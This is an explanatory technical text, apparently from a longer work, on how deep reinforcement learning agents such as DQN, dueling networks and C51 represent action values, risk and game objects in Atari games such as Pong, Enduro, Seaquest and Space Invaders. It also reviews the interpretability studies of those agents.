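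In the last row every gap is zero again. A small gap means only that the choice of action hardly matters, which is true both when the agent is safe and when it can no longer avoid a miss or crash. Telling these two cases apart requires looking at the highest action value.

### Four moments of a Pong rally

*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis and colleagues, 2015), the *Nature* paper on the larger DQN, plots a trained network's action values during a Pong rally and highlights four moments. The agent's paddle is on the right.

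At the first moment, the ball is moving towards the agent's paddle, and all the action values are around 0.7. At the second moment, the agent starts to move its paddle towards the ball. The value of "up" stays high, while the value of "down" drops to −0.9. At the third moment, the agent hits the ball by pressing "up". The values keep rising until the fourth moment, when the ball reaches the left edge and every action value reflects the point the agent is about to win.

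If "up" was still worth about 0.7 at the second moment, the gap to "down" was about 1.6, although the highest value hadn't dropped.

The numbers are close to those in the simplified rally. If only the next point is counted, a value of 0.7 corresponds to a certain win 35 decisions away, and −0.9 to a certain loss 10 decisions away. The 0.7 could also be an average over wins and losses, since the outcome of the rally is still uncertain at the first moment.

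Taken literally, the −0.9 means that pressing "down" once loses the ball, however well the agent plays afterwards. That may be right, if the paddle had only just enough time left to reach the ball. Or the network may have learned that a paddle moving away from the ball at this distance usually misses, without computing whether it could still turn back. A researcher with the trained network could test this by restoring the exact moment, pressing "down" once, and letting the agent play on to see whether it reaches the ball.

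An action's value also depends on the points played after a miss, because Pong continues until one side has 21 and a good agent will probably win the next point. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) lists an average winning margin of 19.5 points for DQN. Suppose the agent loses the point ten decisions after the wrong press, and the action values are back at 0.7 another 15 decisions later. The return for "down" is then −0.90 + 0.78 × 0.7, or about −0.36. Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper explains the −0.9 by the lost point alone, which is correct only if the network's estimate of reward from the rest of the game was close to zero.

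One possible reason is that a well-trained agent rarely moves the wrong way at this moment, except when it takes a random action, so its replay memory contains few steps that would correct the estimate.

The rise in value after the hit is consistent with a return that the opponent can't reach. The curve doesn't show whether the network predicted this from the ball, the opponent's paddle or both.

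### How accurate the values need to be

If the agent's estimate for "down" is half a point too low, it still presses "up". In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand worked out how much error an agent can tolerate. With two actions, the agent picks the right one as long as each estimate is wrong by less than half the gap between their true values. In the simplified rally with five decisions left, the gap is 1.65, so each estimate can be off by as much as 0.82. When the gap is tiny, the wrong action is worth almost as much as the right one.

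To turn this into a general result, Farahmand assumed that small gaps are rare. If *t* is some small gap size, the share of situations with a gap between zero and *t* must be at most

c × tᶻ

where c and z are constants of the game. A larger z means fewer close calls. The reward that the agent gives up by acting on its estimates is then at most a constant times E¹⁺ᶻ, where E is the largest error in any action value. With z = 1, halving the error cuts this limit to a quarter.

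Farahmand also tested a small problem, a random walk along a chain of 500 positions. The error in the values shrank by 5% with each round of calculation, but the loss from acting on them shrank almost twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. At those rates, 50 rounds would cut the error to about 8% of its starting size and the loss to under 1%. The proof covers only problems with two actions, but its reasoning is grounds for caution with Atari agents too. Skilful dodging is evidence that a network ranks the actions correctly when it matters, but much weaker evidence that it has estimated how bad a collision would be.

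In Seaquest, the best and second-best actions mostly have very similar values. Wang and colleagues trained a Double DQN on the game and measured an average gap of about 0.04 between the two, in situations with an average value of about 15. If the two estimates were wrong by just over 0.02 in opposite directions, which is less than one part in 700, the agent's choice could change. The researchers warn that a little noise in training can reorder the actions and make the agent's behaviour switch abruptly.

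The average gap can be small even if the gap is large in rare emergencies. For example, if the gap were zero in 99 situations out of 100 and 4 in the other, the average would be 0.04. Also, with 18 actions available, the second-best is often nearly the same as the best. The average therefore doesn't measure how strongly the Double DQN responded to sharks.

The learning rule also affects the gaps between action values. Bellemare and colleagues show why with an agent that can eat cake at every step. Each slice earns a point but may lead to a state with a large negative value. The usual action value for eating is the value of eating one slice and then abstaining for good, so the gap between eating and abstaining is small. At a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is nearly twice as large if the agent keeps eating.

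One of their remedies, advantage learning, lowers the training target of each action by a fraction α of that action's current gap. Under exact learning, this divides the original gap by 1 − α, so α = 0.9 would make it ten times as large without changing the best action's value. In one recorded game of Space Invaders, networks trained with the new rules had much larger gaps and lower values than a DQN. A gap of 1.6 in a DQN is therefore not comparable with the same gap in an agent that uses advantage learning, even in the same game state.

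### Splitting the prediction in two

A plain DQN doesn't separate how good a situation is from how much the choice of action matters. The dueling network of Wang and colleagues does. It keeps DQN's convolutional layers but then divides into two streams, each with its own layer of 512 units. The value stream outputs a single number, V. The advantage stream outputs one number A for each action, meant to express how much better or worse that action is than the others. The network combines them into action values:

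Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − mean of A(s, a′) over all actions a′

The network needs the subtraction because a sum doesn't determine its parts. Suppose a car is close ahead, and the values are 4 for steering left, 4 for steering right and 1 for driving straight. Without the subtraction, V = 4 with advantages of 0, 0 and −3 would produce these values, but so would V = 1 with advantages of 3, 3 and 0. Training could shift any amount from one stream to the other, and Wang and colleagues report that the version without the subtraction performed poorly. Once the network subtracts the mean advantage, V has to be 3, and the advantages become 1, 1 and −2.

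They also tried subtracting the highest advantage instead of the mean. V would then be 4, the value of the best action, which is closer to the usual meaning of a situation's value. They preferred the mean because it made training more stable. With the maximum, the other outputs have to compensate for every change in the best action's advantage, but the mean changes more slowly.

With this choice, the value stream's output V is exactly the average of the action values, because averaging the formula over all actions cancels the advantages. In the example, all three actions might have been worth 4 before the car came close, and V would have been 4. With the car ahead, V is 3, although the best action is still worth 4. An escapable threat can therefore lower V in a dueling network without changing a DQN's value estimate.

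The split also changes what the network learns from a crash. Suppose the agent drives straight on, hits a car, and training lowers the value of that action. If training adjusted the outputs of the two streams directly, the values of the other eight actions would each fall 47% as much, because all nine share V. Training a plain DQN directly changes only the output for the chosen action, although the other outputs can shift through shared hidden units. The dueling network can therefore learn sooner that being close behind a car is bad, but it needs more experience to learn that steering away is fine.

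Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of sharing V in a small maze of three corridors, where they could calculate the correct values. With five actions, the dueling network and an ordinary one learned equally fast. Wang and colleagues then added five or fifteen actions that did nothing, and the dueling network learned faster. It also beat an ordinary network of similar size on 43 of 57 Atari games, including 26 of the 30 with 18 actions.

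### What the two streams responded to in Enduro

In Enduro, the player races to overtake other cars. A collision doesn't end the game, but it slows the player down, so the player passes fewer cars. Wang and colleagues trained a dueling network on the game with the Double DQN learning rule, then made gradient saliency maps for it. One map showed how sensitive V was to each input pixel. The other showed the same for the advantage of the action that the network ranked highest.

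At one moment, when the road ahead was clear, V was sensitive to the road, especially near the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score display. The advantage was not very sensitive to any part of the picture. At the other moment, a car was directly in front, and the advantage map highlighted it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the value stream had learned to use the road, and the advantage stream had learned to use cars only when a collision was close.

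Part of this result follows from the design. V adds the same amount to every action, so it can't affect which one comes out highest. If the agent steers around a car because it is there, the car must have changed the advantages. But the network learned to make V depend on the horizon and to keep the advantages insensitive to the rest of the road, neither of which the design required.

These observations come from two moments in one game, although Wang and colleagues also released videos. Two frames can illustrate a pattern, but they can't show how often it holds or how close a car must be before it begins to affect the advantages. A plot of the action gap against the distance to the next car would show this.

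The maps also don't show whether a feature raises or lowers V, because they use the absolute value of the gradient. A car on the horizon is both a chance to score and a possible obstacle, much like an enemy in Seaquest, and the map would look the same whichever way it changed V. The score display may affect V because it indicates how much of the race is left, or only because it correlated with high or low returns during training.

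Comparing the brightness of a value map with that of an advantage map is also risky because values can be hundreds of times larger than the differences between actions. Comparing the two advantage maps, with and without a car, is safer.

The dueling network averaged 2,258 points in Enduro, against 1,212 for Double DQN and 729 for DQN. Better handling of nearby cars may not explain the difference. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the dueling network scored 0 and DQN scored 30.8, so a separate stream for advantages evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent learns to cope with traffic.

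### A separate map for every action

The Enduro maps cover only the highest-ranked action. *Action Q-Transformer* (Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that produces a map for each action. The network is a variant of Rainbow and uses the same formula as the dueling network, including the subtraction of the mean, so its V is also an average over actions.

The difference lies in its built-in attention layers. Each layer gives the positions in the image weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The network divides the screen into a 7×7 grid. A first block, the encoder, relates the grid positions to one another and supplies the value branch. A second block, the decoder, receives a separate query for each action, weighs the positions anew for each query, and supplies the advantages. *Visual Explanation using Attention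 Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had also made separate maps for behaviour and for state value, but in an agent that outputs action probabilities instead of action values.

In Seaquest, the encoder gave high weight to fish in all the frames that Itaya and colleagues show, but to the oxygen gauge only when the oxygen was running out. Its attention to the gauge therefore depended on danger, which fits the correlation between value and oxygen that Zahavy and colleagues found in a DQN.

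The decoder put high weights on a fish in the upper left for the action that moves the submarine up and right, and on a fish in the lower left for the action that moves it down and right. Itaya and colleagues describe these fish as lying where the submarine would go, but only the vertical direction matches. That may be the direction that matters, because the submarine fires sideways and has to be level with its target. The agent chose down and right, then turned and fired at the lower fish.

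These examples support the Enduro division only in part. In both games, the value of a situation and the advantages of single actions can depend on different parts of the screen. But in Enduro the advantages were sensitive to a car when it threatened a collision, while in Seaquest the decoder's weights highlighted fish as targets. Itaya and colleagues don't describe a Seaquest frame in which a fish is about to hit the submarine and one move would save it. The value branch used fish in every frame shown, whether they were near or far.

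Their Breakout frames are more like the Pong rally. In one frame, the weights for "left" and "right" fell on the corresponding sides of the paddle. In another, with the ball approaching, the weights for every action fell on the paddle, and more strongly for actions with higher values. In the fighting game Kung Fu Master, the weights for attacking moves fell on an enemy entering from the left. When an enemy was close to the player, the weights for "left" and "right" fell on the side towards which the player would move. This could mean that the network's value for a move depends on whether the way is clear, but the weights would look the same if they only followed the direction of the move.

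Attention weights are also an uncertain guide to which pixels matter. The encoder mixes information from the whole grid into each position before the decoder assigns its weights, so when the decoder puts a high weight on a fish's square, it may be using information about something else.

On Seaquest, the basic network scored below Rainbow, so Itaya and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the action values of a trained Rainbow agent. They reduced the weight of the imitation to zero over the first half of training. The Seaquest maps come from this second network, so some of what they show may come from Rainbow's values.

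## Space Invaders: how the network groups situations and predicts the chance of losing

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of invaders. The invaders march from side to side, gradually descend and fire lasers, while orange bunkers give the player some cover. The game never takes points away, so a DQN can learn about lasers only from the lives it loses to them.

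### Lasers missing from the input

The 2013 agent missed the blinking lasers when it acted on every fourth frame. Some objects appear only on odd frames because the console could display only a few at once. If the lasers did too, an agent acting on frames 0, 4, 8 and 12 would receive only even frames, so none of the four images in its stack would show a laser. If it acted on frames 0, 3, 6 and 9 instead, two of the four would. Mnih and colleagues switched to this interval for Space Invaders, the only setting they changed between their seven games.

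The switch also changes the return slightly. The agent now makes 20 decisions a second instead of 15, so a point one second away counts for 0.82 instead of 0.86.

An invisible laser can still affect the values, but only as an average risk. Suppose a screen is worth 5 when no laser is coming and 0 when one is about to hit, and a laser is coming 5% of the time. If the network receives the same images in both cases, it can learn only one value for them, which is the average, 4.75. That is slightly too low when the agent is safe and far too high when it is about to die. The network also can't learn when to dodge, because its input is the same whether or not a laser is coming.

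In 2015, Mnih and colleagues applied a single fix to all games. For every pixel, their agent keeps the higher of its colour values in the current and previous frames. A laser drawn on frame 3 therefore appears in the image for frame 4, so the agent can act on every fourth frame again. This works because the lasers are bright and the background is dark, but it would erase a dark object that flickered against a bright background.

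Even with the lasers visible, the 2013 agent averaged only 581 points, while the human expert's median was 3,690. In its best game it scored 1,075, less than the 1,720 of an earlier agent produced by an evolutionary method. Mnih and colleagues list Space Invaders among the games that need a long-term strategy.

### Full, half-cleared and nearly empty screens

For the 2015 paper, Mnih and colleagues let a trained DQN play Space Invaders for two hours of game time, during which it made about 108,000 decisions. They used t-SNE to map the activity of the last hidden layer and coloured each dot by the network's value estimate.

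The estimates were high for screens full of invaders and for nearly cleared screens, but lower for partly cleared ones. According to Mnih and colleagues, the network has learned that clearing a screen brings a new one full of invaders, while a partly cleared screen offers less immediate reward.

An example with invented numbers shows how discounting produces this pattern. Suppose a full screen is worth 8. On a nearly empty screen, the agent hits the last invader in 20 decisions, and the new screen appears 30 decisions later. The return is 0.82 for the last invader plus 0.61 × 8 for the new screen, or about 5.7. On a half-cleared screen, the agent scores once every 25 decisions and needs 300 decisions to reach the next screen. The remaining invaders contribute about 3.8 and the new screen 0.4, for a total of 4.2.

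If this explanation is right, the network's estimate for a nearly empty screen depends on a reward that isn't visible yet. But a nearly empty screen may also be safer, because fewer invaders are left to fire at the player, and a lower risk of dying would raise the return too. The map can't separate the two effects. A researcher could test the first by retraining the agent on a version of the game that ends when the screen is clear. If the later reward explains the high estimates for nearly empty screens, they should then disappear.

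The network gives a full screen one of its highest values, even though a full screen also has the most invaders that can fire at the player. As in Seaquest, the points available from enemies seem to affect the estimate more than the danger does.

Mnih and colleagues also found screens that looked quite different but lay close together on the map and had similar values. The visible difference was in the orange bunkers, which they say matter little near the end of a level. The network's design makes such groupings likely because the last hidden layer is used only to compute action values, so training does not directly encourage it to preserve a visual difference that doesn't affect the return.

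The map reflects more than value, though. Full screens and nearly empty ones both have high values, but the examples Mnih and colleagues show lie in opposite corners. The network's hidden activity therefore distinguishes two situations that are promising for different reasons.

### Screens from human play

A DQN trains on screens from its own play, so its hidden activity might be well organised only for situations it tends to reach. To check this, Mnih and colleagues ran the network on 30 minutes of human play and two hours of the agent's play, then placed both sets of situations on one map. The two sets had similar structure, and their clusters overlapped. Mnih and colleagues conclude that what the network learned carries over to play by others, and that the agent passes through sequences of situations like those in human play.

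Space Invaders is an easy game for this check because every player, whatever their style, starts with a screen full of invaders and gradually clears it. Seaquest would be a harder test because human experts collect divers in parts of the sea that some agents never visit.

The overlap also doesn't show that the values for the human screens were accurate. Comparing them with the points the human went on to score wouldn't show whether they were, because a DQN estimates the return from the best play from that moment on. A better test would be to restore each human situation in the emulator, let the agent take over, and compare its return with the prediction.

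### Fifty-one returns instead of one average

Each colour on the map represents a single number, and a low value can mean either few points to come or a high risk of death. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) changes DQN's output to distinguish the two. Its agent, C51, has the same convolutional layers as the 2015 DQN, but for each action it outputs 51 probabilities, one for each possible return from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. Space Invaders has six actions, so C51 has 306 outputs instead of six.

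An invented choice between two actions shows what the extra outputs add:

| Action | Chance of return 0 | Chance of return 4 | Chance of return 8 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under cover | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4 |
| Step out and shoot | 50% | 0% | 50% | 4 |

Suppose one action always returns 4, while another is equally likely to kill the player at once, for a return of 0, or to return 8. A DQN that has learned the mean returns outputs 4 for both actions, so its action values don't show which one might be fatal. C51, which predicts a distribution over returns, would assign half the probability for the second action to 0.

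To train C51, the procedure takes the 51 probabilities for the best action in the next situation. As in DQN's target, it multiplies each return by 0.99 and adds the reward. The result usually falls between two of the 51 returns, so the procedure splits its probability between them, giving more to the closer one. For example, with a reward of 1, a return of 4 becomes 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96, so 60% of its probability goes to 4.8 and 40% to 5.2, which keeps the mean at 4.96. At a terminal state, all the probability goes to the reward for the last step, which is 0 if the player dies without scoring.

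C51 still chooses the action with the highest mean return,

Q(s, a) = z₁·p₁ + z₂·p₂ + … + z₅₁·p₅₁

where each z is one of the 51 returns and p is its predicted probability. With the two actions above, C51 would be indifferent, although its outputs include the 50% chance of death. Bellemare and colleagues left other ways of choosing actions from the distribution to future work. Predicting a risk doesn't make this agent any more cautious about it.

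### How DQN's error clipping affects the estimated risk

The 2015 DQN's training method can distort even an estimate of the mean. The 2013 version trained on the squared error, which pulls a prediction towards the mean of its targets. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues limited the error used in each update to between −1 and 1 to make training more stable. This limit, which is separate from reward clipping, reduces the effect of large errors.

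Suppose an action leads to a return of 5 in 80% of cases and to death, with a return of 0, in the other 20%. The mean return is 4. With errors limited to between −1 and 1, the updates balance at a prediction of 4.75, because the prediction is 0.25 too low in 80% of cases and 4.75 too high in 20%, but the larger error counts only as −1. If the chance of death is 80%, the same calculation gives 0.25, while the mean is 1.

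If the network can adjust the prediction separately for each situation, as this calculation assumes, a 2015 DQN responds too weakly to a small chance of dying and too strongly to a large one. C51 doesn't have this problem, because it learns the probabilities themselves.

### Firing too early

Bellemare and colleagues illustrate C51's predictions with a moment from Space Invaders. Three of the six actions press the fire button, which releases the agent's laser too early and eventually leads to a loss. The network gave each of these actions a significant probability of a return of 0. The other three actions were safe and had similar distributions. Among them, the network slightly favored moving left, which followed the invaders' movement.

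The paper doesn't explain why an early shot is so dangerous. One likely reason is that the player can have only one shot in flight. After a miss, the cannon can't fire again until the shot has left the screen, even if an invader comes within range.

C51 otherwise follows the 2015 training procedure, in which losing any life counts as terminal. The probability on a return of 0 should therefore reflect the chance that the agent loses a life before it scores again, even if the game goes on. If the agent hit an invader first, the return would be close to 1. A return of 0 can also mean the next point is very far away, but long gaps are unlikely in a game with so many targets.

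The action gap in Pong showed only that one action was much worse than another. In this Space Invaders example, the distribution also shows that the difference comes from a chance of losing everything.

The same separation would help with an enemy that is both a target and a threat. If an enemy in Seaquest has a one-in-six chance of killing the submarine but otherwise raises the value from 5 to around 6, the expected value stays at about 5. In C51's output, about 17% of the probability would move to 0 and the rest to around 6.

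The paper includes several more frames of this kind. In one pair from Space Invaders, the distribution has several separate peaks in the first frame, and the second shows "a more certain demise", according to the caption. Two Seaquest frames contrast a submarine that might hit a fish with one that is certain to hit one. In Q\*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, the network predicted which hops would be fatal. Bellemare and colleagues chose these frames because they were particularly interesting and don't report how often the network missed a danger or predicted one that never came.

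The distributions also don't show which object causes the risk. Experiments that blur parts of the screen offer some evidence about this, including evidence of how another agent, A3C, aims at aliens.

### What the predicted chance of losing measures

The emulator is deterministic, so the same game state followed by the same actions should always lead to the same result. Bellemare and colleagues give three sources of the randomness that C51 learns: different game states can look identical in the input, the agent's behaviour changes during training, and the network makes errors.

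The first source occurs in Pong, where the exact moment a point registers depends on values in the console's memory that don't appear on the screen. Over five successive frames, C51's prediction had two peaks, one for a point still to come and one for a point already received. The lasers missing from the 2013 input are a similar case. If C51 had received those images, it should have put 5% of the probability on 0 for the screen in the earlier example, whether or not a laser was coming.

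A prediction of 30% on a return of 0 is therefore roughly an estimate that 30% of situations that look like this one end without another point. Bellemare and colleagues stress that the distribution represents randomness in the outcome, not the network's uncertainty about how the game works. A network could be completely wrong about a new kind of enemy and still put almost all its probability on a high return.

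The width of a distribution is a poor measure of danger. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that many of the distributions looked like smooth bell curves, since a deterministic game should produce one or two sharp values. They think this happens because the algorithm repeatedly splits probability between neighbouring returns. A return of exactly 0 doesn't spread in this way if the agent scores no points before losing, because 0.99 × 0 is still 0. A separate peak at 0 is therefore better evidence of a predicted loss than a broad curve.

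The predicted chance of losing can also be less stable than the value. Suppose that in the next situation the player can stay safely under cover or step out, with a 50% chance of death. If C51 estimates the value of staying at 4.01 and of stepping out at 4.00, the target for the previous step includes no chance of death. A change of 0.02 in one estimate can reverse the order, and the target then includes the 50% chance of death, even though its mean has hardly changed. Bellemare and colleagues prove that even under repeated exact updates, the distributions may never settle, although the means approach the correct values exponentially fast. They leave open whether this happens in practice, and suspect that gradual training averages the competing distributions.

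A researcher could check the predicted probabilities by collecting every moment at which C51 gave a return of 0 a probability of about 30% and counting how many led to that return. Bellemare and colleagues did a comparable check on a small grid where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff and makes a random move 10% of the time. They simulated 10,000 runs from each position and compared the actual returns with the learned distributions. C51's method captured the spread of returns well, and much better than an alternative training method. They didn't report such a comparison for Atari, where the network has to estimate the risk from pixels.

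The scores suggest that predicting distributions helps, although not equally in every game:

| Game | DQN | Dueling network | C51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 1,692 | 6,427 | 5,747 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 50,254 | 266,434 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,086 | 6,284 | 3,415 |
| Private Eye | 147 | 103 | 15,095 |

Bellemare and colleagues argue that C51 does well because it represents losing and surviving as separate outcomes instead of averaging them into a return that never occurs. But the dueling network, which predicts only the average return, scored higher in Space Invaders, so an agent can play that game well without separating the outcomes. In Ms. Pac-Man, where ghosts are the main danger, C51 did only slightly better than DQN.

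Private Eye, a detective game, rarely gives rewards. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that distributions are better at passing information about rare events back to earlier situations. Deaths are also rare in the replay memory, so distributions might help there too, but we can't tell from the scores whether they do.

### Images made to excite an output unit

Another way to study an output unit is to create an image that makes it respond strongly. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released the Atari Zoo, a collection of trained agents with software for this and other methods. The software starts with four 84×84 images of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activity of one chosen unit. The final images needn't resemble anything that can happen in the game. To make them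 clearer, the researchers randomly shifted the images by a few pixels during the process, and for some they also favoured smoothness and removed pixels that contributed nothing.

Such and colleagues tried this on a DQN and a Rainbow agent trained on Seaquest. Rainbow uses C51's method, so its output units represent the probabilities of particular returns. They describe Rainbow's first output unit as the probability of a low reward, and the image for that unit appeared to contain the submarine's location and the seabed. They also created images that raised or lowered the DQN's action values, but those images weren't interpretable.

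One possible reason is that a DQN's action value combines everything that affects the return. More enemies, more oxygen and a safer position can all raise it, so an image that maximizes it may mix traces of all three. A unit for one particular return has a narrower task. But Rainbow also differs from DQN in other parts of training, and the published comparison uses one representative run of each agent.

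It's also unclear whether Rainbow's image is related to dying. In C51, the lowest of the 51 returns is −10, which Seaquest never produces because it doesn't subtract points. If Rainbow's first output unit follows the same order, the image shows what would push the network towards predicting this impossible return. The unit for a return of 0 would be more informative about death, but Such and colleagues don't show an image for it.

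DQN may still have features for objects, even though the images for its outputs were unreadable. When Such and colleagues applied the method to the third convolutional layer, the images for both agents seemed to contain particular kinds of objects and blinking patterns. In Pong, they contained vertical lines and small ball-like shapes. One Rainbow unit for Seaquest produced an image of objects that blink between frames. The real game images that activated this unit most showed a blinking submarine about to explode because it had run out of oxygen.

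## What the hidden layers encode about game objects

A DQN has to build any representation of a game object, such as a shark or a ghost, from brightness values. Each unit in its convolutional layers connects to only part of the screen, which limits where these representations can form.

### How much of the screen one unit covers

In the network Mnih and colleagues designed, each first-layer filter covers 8×8 pixels and moves four pixels at a time. Each second-layer filter covers a 4×4 block of first-layer responses. The first response in a row spans eight pixels and the other three add four each, so the filter covers a patch 8 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels wide. Neighbouring second-layer responses start eight pixels apart, and each third-layer filter covers a 3×3 block of them, so its patch is 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels wide.

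| Layer | Patch of the input | Share of the screen's width |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8×8 pixels | 10% |
| Second convolution | 20×20 pixels | 24% |
| Third convolution (2015 only) | 36×36 pixels | 43% |

Two points 36 or more pixels apart, horizontally or vertically, never fall into the same patch. A third-layer unit can detect a shark right in front of the submarine, but not the combination of a submarine on the left and a shark entering on the right. Only the dense layer receives information about both. In the 2013 network, which has no third convolution, the limit is 20 pixels.

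Suppose one input to a dense unit is 1 when the submarine is at a certain place on the left, and another is 1 when a shark is at a certain place on the right. If the unit adds the two inputs and subtracts 1, the result is positive only when both objects are in those places. The output layer can then lower the value of moving right whenever this unit is active.

That unit covers only one pair of positions. With 49 grid positions for each object, there are 2,401 pairs, but the 2015 network has 512 dense units, so it can't have a separate unit for each pair. Unlike a filter, the dense layer also doesn't reuse its weights across the screen, so what it learns from a shark in one position doesn't necessarily carry over to a shark in another.

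Some relations need far fewer units. In Pong, one dense unit could have weights that grow with the height of the ball and fall with the height of the paddle. Whenever the ball is higher than the paddle, the unit's activity would then follow the difference between their heights. A second unit with the opposite weights would do the same when the paddle is higher.

### Filters for shapes and for motion

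A first-layer filter has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights, one for each pixel of its patch in each of the four stacked frames, so it can respond to movement. For example, a filter might have positive weights on one spot in the newest frame and equal negative weights on the same spot in the oldest. It would output zero for a bunker that stays still and a positive value for a bright missile that has just arrived. If the positive weights instead shift right from each frame to the next, the filter responds most strongly to an object moving right at the same speed.

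A single filter can follow only fairly slow objects in this way, because an object must move less than eight pixels in a fifth of a second to stay inside the patch for all four frames. An object that crosses the screen in less than about 2.1 seconds is too fast for one filter, but later layers can still detect it by combining one filter's response to the old position with another's response to the new one.

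Such and colleagues examined the first-layer filters of several kinds of agent. Networks trained on photographs nearly always develop sharp edge detectors in this layer. Atari agents that learn by gradient descent, as DQN does, developed edge-like filters only sometimes, and these were never as sharp, perhaps because the games are visually simple.

The filters often had similar patterns for all four frames, with weaker weights on the older ones. Such and colleagues suggest that the present frame has more influence on the learning signal. A filter like this mainly detects a shape, but its output also gives some information about motion. If its weights from newest to oldest are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it outputs 1.6 for an object present only in the two newest frames and 0.6 for one present only in the two oldest.

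By the third layer, a single unit can respond to a whole object. Such and colleagues found a unit that detects the submarine in an Ape-X agent, a DQN variant that trains on many copies of the game at once. They spotted the unit in a video that showed all the network's activity beside the game, then searched recorded play for the image patches that activated it most. They don't report how often the unit responded to other things.

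### Rebuilding DQN's play from hand-made features

If a DQN mainly uses small shapes, their relative positions and their recent movement, then an agent given hand-written features that capture the same information should score similarly. Liang, Machado, Talvitie and Bowling tested this in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent checks the screen against a fixed list of yes-or-no features and, without any hidden layers, calculates each action's value by adding up the learned weights for the features that are present.

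They built up the list in stages:

- The basic features divide the screen into 16×14 tiles and record which of the console's 128 colours each tile contains. There are 28,672 of them.
- B-PROS adds pairs of colours at a given offset, such as yellow three tiles below red, anywhere on the screen.
- B-PROST adds pairs in which one colour comes from the current screen and the other from five frames earlier.
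- Blob-PROST replaces the colours of single pixels with blobs, which are connected regions of one colour, and locates the centre of each on a finer grid. It has 114,702,400 possible features, most of which never occur.

A shark three tiles to the right of the submarine activates the same offset feature wherever the two are on the screen, so a single weight can lower the value of moving right in all these situations. A DQN's dense layer can't do this. Another feature records that the shark was four tiles to the right of the submarine's current position five frames ago, which lets the agent tell an approaching shark from a retreating one.

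An older feature set, BASS, recorded pairs of colours at fixed places on the screen. With the same amount of training, an agent using BASS lost at Pong by 19 points on average, while one using B-PROS won by 4.9. B-PROS beat all four older feature sets in 41 of 53 games. Since the learning method stayed the same, this is good evidence that relative position matters in these games.

With longer training, 200 million frames per run, the later stages mostly brought further gains:

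| Game | B-PROS | B-PROST | Blob-PROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Breakout | 7.1 | 15.0 | 46.7 |
| Enduro | 34.9 | 207.7 | 257.0 |
| Seaquest | 1,366 | 1,637 | 1,664 |
| Space Invaders | 505 | 583 | 723 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,403 | 5,544 | 4,626 |

Liang and colleagues then compared Blob-PROST with the published DQN scores on 49 games. They trained Blob-PROST 24 times on each game, while the DQN scores came from one run per game. Blob-PROST's median run beat DQN in 21 games, and its best run did so in 32. DQN reached 75% of a human player's score in 29 games, while Blob-PROST's median run reached that level in 20 and its best run in 34.

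The middle run is the fairer comparison, because picking the best of 24 favours Blob-PROST. But the DQN scores also came from the best network saved during training, and DQN had the life-loss signal, which Blob-PROST did not use. Liang and colleagues conclude that their agent is competitive with DQN, though probably slightly worse overall.

So an agent can play many of these games about as well as a DQN without learning any features of its own. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a DQN has developed a concept of a ghost or a submarine. But a DQN's hidden layers may not compute the same offsets as Blob-PROST, since two agents can reach similar scores by different means.

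Results for individual games suggest that they do differ. Liang and colleagues note that DQN does especially well in shooting games, where it may predict future positions better, and in games that depend on the whole screen, such as Breakout and Space Invaders. Features for pairs of objects can't easily represent a wall of bricks or a fleet of invaders.

Blob-PROST outperformed DQN in some games where it is easy to die. Liang and colleagues suspect that DQN does worse there because its training episodes end at each lost life, but Roderick and colleagues found that their DQN learned faster when episodes ended this way. In Ms. Pac-Man, colour may be another reason, because blue and normal ghosts activate different Blob-PROST features but are harder to tell apart in DQN's greyscale input.

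### Reading positions from hidden activity

A probe can show more directly what a hidden layer contains. A researcher freezes a trained network, records its hidden activity on many screens, and trains a simple classifier to predict some fact about the game from that activity. A linear probe only adds up weighted activities, so if it succeeds, the fact was already in a form that the next layer could easily use.

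The method needs a correct answer for every screen. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) obtained these answers from the console's memory. Annotated copies of the games' code showed which bytes hold values such as each object's position, the score and the number of lives. The benchmark covers 308 variables in 22 games.

The networks Anand and colleagues compared have convolutional layers modelled on the 2013 DQN but adapted to full-size screens, and they output 256 numbers. None of them was a DQN. One was untrained, with random weights. Most of the others learned from recorded screens without using the score. The most successful of these, ST-DIM, learned to tell whether pieces of two screens came from consecutive moments of play. As an upper reference point, they also trained a network on the correct answers.

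They trained each probe on 35,000 screens and graded it with the F1 score, which combines how many of a classifier's answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect probe gets 1. These averages are for screens from an agent that moved at random:

| What the probe predicts | Always guessing the commonest value | Untrained network | ST-DIM | Network trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
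| Position of the player | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Position of small objects, such as balls and missiles | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Position of other objects, including enemies | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The untrained network did surprisingly well on enemies and other large objects. Random filters still respond differently to different shapes and positions, so a probe can recover a lot from them. A probe of a trained DQN is therefore evidence of learning only if it beats a probe of an untrained copy. Small objects were the hardest for every network in the table, and they include many of the threats in these games, such as lasers and a ball about to pass the paddle.

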